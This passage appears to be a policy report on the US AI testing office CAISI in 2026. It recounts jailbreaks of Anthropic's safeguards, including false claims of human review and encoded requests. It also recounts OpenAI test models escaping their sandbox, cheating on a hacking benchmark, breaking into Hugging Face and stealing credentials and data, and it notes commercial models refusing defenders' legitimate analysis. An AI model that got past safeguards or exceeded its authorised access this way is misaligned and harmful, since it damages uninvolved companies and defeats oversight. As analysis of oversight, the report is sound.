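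Labs also have a reputational reason to cooperate. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that a lab would not want to see the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". They propose that labs let CAISI test any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which might be able to use an existing fund to help likely victims prepare. Once a lab agreed to testing, every later step would rely on powers the government already has, but none would let the government delay the release.

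Ball and Frazier also expected labs to cooperate to avoid mandatory rules. The timing in May 2026 fits this explanation. The day before CAISI announced its three new agreements, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering a review system for new models. CAISI must have been negotiating for longer than a day, so the reports did not cause the deals. But the companies could see the pressure building. The review that Executive Order 14409 set up in June was voluntary.

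CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI during procurement, according to NIST. The memorandum does not require sellers to sign an agreement with CAISI, but a company that wants federal customers would be unwise to fall out with the office that helps test the products. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were a form of "political insurance" for the businesses that buy these companies' models, especially those that have or want federal contracts.

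If so, the insurance leaves a lot uncovered. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign, but the Department of Defense still designated it a security risk in March 2026. Patience took this to show that the government can sanction a company whose ethics clash with its national security demands, even if the company has an agreement with CAISI.

Refusing could also annoy the White House, and companies seem to take its wishes seriously even when it has issued no order. In a later episode, the administration reversed its request that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not give the British institute new models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report in the Telegraph. It is unclear how far the companies had complied, but it was news in October 2026 that they could share their models with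 an ally without getting into trouble at home. An administration could apply the same pressure to make companies cooperate with CAISI, although it could just as easily ask them to stop.

A large developer that refused would therefore probably lose some useful testing and some goodwill in Washington, and would face brief bad publicity. By May 2026 these consequences had been enough to bring in five of the most important companies. Meta, which also develops large models, was not among them.

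### Whether cooperation gets deeper access than compulsion

Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that it lets testers see more than a legal order would. A company under a legal order tends to hand over only what the order describes, after legal review, while one that wants the test to succeed will explain how its system works and point out the parts that worry it.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI to test its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get forbidden help from a model. The testers received prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. They also got internal documents on the system's design and known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores, which let a tester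 see whether a failed attack nearly worked and adjust the next attempt. Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day during critical phases.

With this access, the testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a "universal jailbreak", a method that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that Anthropic's usual detection missed it. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. Anthropic did not separate CAISI's findings from those of the British institute, so it is difficult to credit either office with a particular discovery.

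OpenAI gave the British testers similar help. It let them read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, switched off account bans during testing, and built custom configurations in response to what they found. Between May and August 2025 the teams met about once a week, and the testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can go deeper than one-off evaluations before release. A subpoena can obtain documents, but it would be a poor way to get engineers to keep adapting a test system.

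All of this shows that voluntary access can be deep, but not that compulsory access would be shallower. Neither company had a compulsory system to compare it with, and both would presumably prefer not to have one. Banking suggests that voluntary cooperation and legal powers can coexist. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks under laws that entitle them to the banks' records, and bankers still talk to them all the time. The bankers may be forthcoming partly because they know the examiners could insist.

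Ball and Frazier doubt that the President has the authority to force a developer to submit a model for vetting, because they think the Defense Production Act doesn't neatly cover the compelled disclosure of a model. They read the Act more narrowly than Bullock does in defending the 2024 reporting rule, although demanding a model is also a bigger step than demanding a report about one. If they are right, then until Congress acts, the government often can't get access to a model unless the developer agrees. This is a strong argument for having the agreements, but it doesn't make them adequate for an emergency.

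A company can end the access whenever it wants, which is the main reply to the cooperation argument. It may not need to withdraw formally, since it can send the next model a few days before launch instead of a few weeks, keep the safeguards on, or stop returning calls about a particular problem. Because the terms are secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had broken any.

Dependence also affects CAISI. It needs a company's goodwill to see the next model, so it has a reason to be careful about how hard it pushes on the current one. There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, and the ChatGPT Agent case suggests that its staff look hard for problems. But asking for the logs of an accident would be harder than pressing a company to fix a software flaw it is grateful to hear about, and CAISI would have to weigh the request against the risk of losing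 access to later models.

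## April to June 2026: a dispute over testing and a model forced offline

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release broadly. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for flaws before attackers found them. Officials in Washington worried that models like this could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of June 9.

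CAISI lost a director in April and much of its expected role in early June. The alarm might instead have made it the government's most important AI office, because it had signed its first agreements to test models for such dangers in 2024. On June 12, its parent department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline, which CAISI had no power to do, whatever its tests found.

### Three directors in three months

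In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, which people attributed partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports instead that the department chose somebody else while Burns was still going through onboarding.

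The hostility went back at least to a contract dispute. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Two months later, it was hard to win support for a former Anthropic employee as head of the office that tests Anthropic's models. A more respectable reason to hesitate was that someone who had recently worked for two of the main developers might find it awkward to judge their models. But CAISI lost a director who knew both companies from the inside.

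The department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months and in the middle of the Hugging Face incident. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman became CAISI's acting director while also running NIST, an agency with about 2,700 positions, where he had been sworn in as director only three weeks earlier.

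The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to complain that it still hadn't. He called the delay "dangerous" and asked for an explanation by September 1 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In one question, he assumes that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, but elsewhere in the letter he says Fall resigned, as the department confirmed.

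Khanna was mainly worried about China. He pointed to reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet, and asked how the department would prevent similar incidents. A permanent director would have had no more power to prevent them than Raman did. But an office that works by persuasion depends a good deal on its head, and a part-time acting head has less time to build relationships with companies and other agencies. In early September ANSI (2026), the private body that coordinates American standards, still described Raman as acting director, and he still held the post in November.

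### Staff and money

CAISI's basic appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Models had become far more capable in that time, and CAISI's work had expanded from two companies' models to five. The loan from a federal technology fund helped, but it was a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

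NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives staff numbers for NIST's whole AI programme, which had 93 positions and $56 million in fiscal 2026. CAISI accounted for about a fifth of the money. NIST says CAISI's teams are small and work in person from offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. The San Francisco office is close to OpenAI and Anthropic, but CAISI staff would need the companies' permission to enter their offices.

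For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and to add 34 positions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the new total at $28 million. CAISI's increase was the only one in the request, which would have cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although about two-thirds of that cut came from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen. The White House apparently wanted CAISI to do more testing, whatever it thought of the center's leadership.

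The new posts would have included five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. None of the job titles mentions incidents or investigations. The request budgets about $144,000 or $169,000 a year for most of these posts, much less than a good AI researcher can earn at a frontier lab. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI needed resources to bring in talented people for "tours of duty".

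Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bill to give CAISI a charter, said at the same hearing that the office would eventually need close to $100 million a year. His bill includes only $20 million because House rules barred it from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, Transformer reported. Neither amount of money could have helped in July 2026, because the 2027 fiscal year did not start until October.

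### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was changing directors, the White House was arguing over a new order on frontier models. It considered making government reviews mandatory, then dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but he postponed it after technology executives had gathered for the ceremony. He told reporters he didn't like "certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version in private on June 2, though some accounts give May 21 as the signing date.

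Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order*, a note from the law firm Jenner & Block, that the revision cut the time for reviewing a model from 90 days to 30. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine such models. The framework followed in August.

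The order divides the work as follows (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency).

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark for cyber capabilities | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST's director |
| Deciding what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
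| Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the benchmark, including NIST's director |
| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, a right to be consulted about the benchmark and the framework, but leaves NIST off the list for the most important decision, which models to cover. A year earlier, the AI Action Plan had put CAISI in the lead for evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

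The government had decent reasons to choose the NSA. The agency breaks into foreign networks, so it can judge whether a model's hacking skills are new or only impressive to outsiders. It also has secure facilities and far more money than CAISI. The drawback is secrecy. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold, and that people outside government will not be able to comment on the criteria, as they normally could on a federal standard.

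Developers who join the framework would give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. Those partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model before the general public. The framework sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer three days and still comply.

The order's threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping with biological weapons would fall outside it, as would one that tended to ignore its instructions. A developer may ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a model used only in-house has no release date. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test.

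Section 3(c) reassured the industry. Under this clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Cooper and colleagues read this as an explicit prohibition on licensing, which slightly overstates its effect. The clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for licensing, but another clause preserves departments' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department has licensing power under export law and used it ten days later.

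The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the voluntary system could fail if big developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Industry lawyers expected companies to feel some pressure anyway. Ropes & Gray thought a framework with wide participation could become a standard that everyone has to meet, and Cooper and colleagues thought a company that skipped testing would face criticism if its model later did harm. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order but wanted Congress to make the reviews compulsory.

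The order does not require anyone to report an accident, and it names no agency to respond to one. The closest provision is section 4, which tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Ropes & Gray advised companies to check whether their own agents might exceed their authorised access. A prosecution can punish someone months or years after a break-in, but prosecutors generally have to show intent, which would be difficult if a company's staff had never meant the agent to attack anybody.

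### Who tests, and who may publish

The order was a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

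The winners also disagreed with each other. By mid-June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross and Fall were both holding technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave, as was Sriram Krishnan, one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy. A company with an urgent problem that month could reasonably have contacted any of four or five offices.

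Cairncross was also one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The Journal described this as a pause while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI could still evaluate models and share results inside the government. The reporting gives no detailed reason for the pause. A plausible one is that a public report on how well a model attacks networks could help an adversary choose a model or reveal how the classified benchmark works.

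But the pause conflicted with two other White House policies. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The 2027 budget request also set a first-year target of eight published evaluation reports on frontier models if Congress granted the requested funding increase, and four if it did not. About $5 million of the increase was for research and publishing evaluations.

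Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its new role, but he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger CAISI a few weeks earlier.

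Some assessments still came out after the pause began. NIST's page on CAISI lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and a joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3, which was about hacking, followed on July 23. It is unclear whether the White House had lifted the pause or was approving reports one at a time. Khanna's August letter suggests that some subjects were still off limits. It cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing on whether Chinese models censor answers or repeat Communist Party positions.

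CAISI had rarely published anything about unreleased American models, so the public lost less than the headlines implied. The damage to CAISI's standing was more serious. An office without legal powers can still warn the public, and a company would find it hard to ignore a warning from the government's own testers. After June, CAISI apparently needed White House permission to issue one.

### The letter of June 12

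In the same week as the Journal's report, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for the general public built on Mythos. Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from using the underlying model's hacking abilities. Anthropic released a related model, Mythos 5, at the same time.

Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards and raised its concerns with the government, where Bessent was its point of contact. CAISI also seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, those evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the President, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

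At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Lutnick. This is a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for a named item. It takes effect immediately and applies only to the recipient, whereas export rules usually apply to everyone who sells a listed product, and changing the list takes time.

This one barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the ban applied inside the country as well as abroad, including to Anthropic employees who were not citizens.

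Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at login. That night it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its less powerful models running. The company apologised and called the letter a misunderstanding.

According to Anthropic, the letter did not specify the danger, but officials had told the company that the bypass was the reason. In a blog post that night, Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow because it unlocked the hacking abilities in only one situation and left the other safeguards intact. The company also believed the same technique would work similarly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. It wrote that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way.

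Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, especially as it had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. But no safeguard on a widely used model has yet stopped every attack, so the comparison with other companies' models was fair. The government's best reply is that Fable 5's safeguards held back more dangerous abilities than most models' did, as Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos implied. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, criticized Anthropic for those warnings, saying the company had written "the legal predicate" itself and treated it as branding.

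### Eighteen days offline

Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In late June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of government-approved organisations. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials.

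Meanwhile Anthropic trained new classifiers to catch the behaviour Amazon had described. The company said they stopped the techniques 99.9 percent of the time, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that CAISI had stress-tested them. The classifiers would also interrupt more programmers doing ordinary coding and debugging.

The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that 18 days had passed since Anthropic pulled the model. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

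CAISI's main visible contribution was to check the repair. According to CIO Dive, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because flaws in the old safeguards had supposedly justified the ban. CAISI's testers may have thought the safeguards strong overall and still considered this bypass serious. Outsiders can't tell, because the quotation comes from Anthropic and CAISI was under orders not to publish its evaluations.

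Other evidence suggests that CAISI had only a minor role. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British AI Security Institute found and none from CAISI. The companies wrote those documents, and CAISI may have reported flaws that they could not discuss in public. But according to Transformer, CAISI was also only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, so its minor role was not limited to the Anthropic case.

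ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that, as access returned, Anthropic promised early government access to new models, faster sharing of information about significant bypasses, and joint safety research. The company also proposed a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses.

These promises bear on the claim that compulsion makes companies less open, because Anthropic responded to a legal order by offering the government more access. But this is only one case, and the offer wasn't entirely voluntary, since Anthropic badly wanted its product back. Other developers may have concluded that whatever they show the government could become grounds for a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the episode might affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary order.

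### Whether the letter was lawful

Congress gave the Commerce Department wide discretion in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. It lets the department act without public rulemaking and exempts most of these decisions from the usual process for challenging an agency in court. The department could also argue that export controls are meant for things like tools for breaking into computer networks.

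The weak point is whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. The model stays on a server, and the customer gets only an answer. For years the department had advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer run software remotely is not in itself an export of the software. The department could reply that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. But that would support restricting only those answers, and most of what people ask a chatbot involves nothing close to controlled technology. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the department withdrew the letter.

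Much of the public criticism was about policy. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI in the Trump administration, called the letter "cartoonish" because the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping the best American models from the British. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the letter to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American labs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by Congress that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

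### What the department could do and CAISI could not

CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 did not show what a developer would do if the government wanted something expensive that the developer thought unjustified. Anthropic's response to the June letter partly answers that question. The company said publicly that the demand was wrong, yet it took its best models away from every customer within hours. The letter was backed by export law, and wilful violations can bring prison sentences. If Fall had instead phoned that Friday and asked for the same thing, Anthropic could have declined and kept both models running while it worked on a fix.

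If CAISI's staff had found the bypass themselves and considered it an emergency, they would have had to convince Lutnick, or the export control officials under him, to send the letter. They also had no way to stop him from sending it if they considered the bypass minor.

The export power is also poorly suited to an AI accident, because it restricts who may have access to a model but not what the model does. American users lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Inside the company, managers know who is a citizen, so a team of American employees could have kept running Fable 5 in any internal test throughout the 18 days without breaking the terms of the letter as Anthropic described them.

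## July 2026: the first days of the Hugging Face incident

On July 11, eleven days after the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Fable 5, OpenAI models began breaking into Hugging Face. They had escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and reached the open internet. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the break-in as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

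OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. It had removed some safeguards, as CAISI often does in its own tests. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the models were trying to cheat by finding the answers online, and they guessed that Hugging Face might have them. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never planned to release.

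### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, which gives times in UTC.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test can go on |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that models have taken administrator control of an internal software server | OpenAI's security team, which tells the software's maker, JFrog, the next day |
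| July 7–8 | Cyber tests resume, and within a day models reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion early that week |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public and law enforcement, but nobody knows whose model it was |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company appears to see the connection |
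| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | OpenAI's security team, which sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and make the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public; reportedly the Trump administration shortly before |
| July 23 | OpenAI staff report the model family's workloads shut down | A White House official says the President's science adviser is monitoring the incident |
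| July 25 | OpenAI halts training and use of the research model | OpenAI |
| July 28 | OpenAI says the models also got into four accounts on four other services | The public |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | OpenAI |

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May, one internal team saw a model exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July 5 compromise did not understand why that activity mattered. They treated the compromise as a server problem, fixed the server and let the tests restart. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

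The public heard nothing about the June and early July compromises until August. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident when it harms somebody else, which may explain the delay. If the models had stopped at OpenAI's own server, the government might never have found out.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whether the system used a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anybody could download. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI had been affected too. OpenAI's report dates this contact to July 17, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental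 attack*, lists it under July 16.

The July 19 alert was about models attacking OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, the models read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, one agent solved the problem it had been assigned.

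While cleaning up on July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after it was broken into. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, although it's unclear when anyone there realised what the name meant. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that week that the company had suspected a frontier lab, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

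OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate for the activity of July 19 but gives OpenAI too much credit for detecting the attack on Hugging Face, which it recognised only after exchanging information with the victim. If the models had stopped their activity after July 13, tracing the attack to them could have taken much longer.

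### What the models reached

The models ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They got administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and created a privileged workload in another. They took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

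The models also reached some users' data, including selected rows from private datasets and a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They put some of this material in public Hugging Face repositories, which they used as a drop box, in some cases encrypting it first. On September 2, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was still asking OpenAI what had happened to the data and credentials (Casar, 2026).

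Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that other people build on, so tampering with them could have spread the damage widely. In its July 16 post, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and had checked that its published software was clean. The models involved in the incident altered one private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody merged it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

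Fortune (2026) reported that most of the attack's roughly 17,600 actions failed, and that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, it used a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face was lucky, because the models had enough access to do far more harm.

The models used one of the four accounts on other services to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left a service open to anyone on the internet, and the models ran code through it. Modal told Axios that its own platform was not compromised (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

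### Who stopped it

Hugging Face and OpenAI took every containment step that either company has described, each on its own systems.

| Step | Who took it | Date | Days since July 11 | Days since the July 20 link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the way in, rebuilding servers, replacing credentials | Hugging Face | By July 16 | 5 or fewer | None yet made |
| Stopping active ExploitGym runs | OpenAI | From July 19 | 8 | One day before |
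| Blocking ExploitGym and cutting research workloads' internet access | OpenAI | July 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Shutting down the model family's workloads and locking its weights | OpenAI | By July 23 | 12 | 3 |
| Halting training and use of the research model and its derivatives | OpenAI | July 25 | 14 | 5 |
| Shutting down a leftover checkpoint (a saved version of a model) | OpenAI | July 29 | 18 | 9 |

Identifying whose models were responsible took nine days from the start of the intrusion, and shutting down the last version that OpenAI has reported took another nine. The attack on Hugging Face was long over by the second nine days, so the delay in shutting down the models did not prolong it. But OpenAI had blocked the test before it stopped the models. For three days after it knew what this model family had done, OpenAI had not reported all of the family's workloads shut down.

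If every workload involving the family had stopped by July 23, it is unclear what training or use was left to halt on July 25. OpenAI says that staff "reported" the workloads shut down by the earlier date, but the checkpoint found on July 29 shows that the report was incomplete. On July 28, OpenAI had told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. Nobody outside the company could have corrected that statement, because only OpenAI could see what was running on its computers.

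Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets trusted defenders use its models for this kind of work.

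### What Washington did

The FBI was probably the first federal agency to hear of the break-in. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by July 16, and Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything. The FBI would have had no suspect at that point. It declined to comment to Fox Business.

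OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its July 21 announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own*. The story relies on one unnamed person and does not identify the officials. If it is right, the officials had less than two days' notice of OpenAI's role, because the company only learned of it on July 20. The briefing may also have been incomplete. The announcement called the research model "pre-release", a description OpenAI corrected a week later, and did not mention the accounts on other services.

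Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Representative Obernolte discussed CAISI's funding at a House hearing on July 22. Obernolte said the disclosure "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", but in FedScoop's account neither man said what CAISI was doing about the incident.

The next day a White House official told Reuters that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The official did not say who had briefed him or what the monitoring involved. As an adviser, Kratsios may have been doing little more than reading updates. Members of Congress introduced bills on frontier AI the same day.

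OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week. The office of Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, confirmed the visit but gave no agenda (Tolomia, 2026). On July 29 Altman told people on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). The White House's deadline for the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 was days away.

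Altman also reportedly planned to show the White House OpenAI's most powerful model that week and seek approval for it. This gave the administration some informal leverage, because OpenAI had a reason to answer officials' questions. It is not publicly known whether officials used that leverage to ask about the incident.

On July 28, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The statement was accurate but incomplete. A month later, the technical report disclosed that one of the models in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own network came from the same family as its next model, Astra. This information would have been useful to officials before they approved anything.

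Congress responded mostly by writing letters. On July 31, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing but set no deadline (letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

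Casar and 28 other House members sent a much longer letter on August 10, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They requested the logs, and answers to 23 questions by August 24. The questions included whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement, other developers or government agencies, and whether it had told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about the software flaws its models had found.

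OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. In his follow-up, Casar complained that the company had withheld the logs and pointed him to material it had already published. On whether it had told any agency, he wrote, "Your response names none." Casar could only set another deadline, because a group of members writing on their own, unlike a congressional committee, cannot issue subpoenas. Senator Hawley opened a separate inquiry on September 10 (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

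### CAISI's part

None of the main public accounts of those days describes any action CAISI took on the incident. The most detailed is OpenAI's technical report. Its section on the initial response names Hugging Face, JFrog, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, and two research groups that reviewed the models' behaviour, METR and Redwood Research. The report does not name any US government agency. In its plan for future incidents, OpenAI says it will settle who decides on pausing tests, isolating systems and notifying affected parties, but it does not mention notifying the government.

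The July 21 announcement and its updates do not name an American agency either. They cite the British AI Security Institute, but only for an earlier evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models can hack. Hugging Face mentioned only law enforcement and outside forensic specialists.

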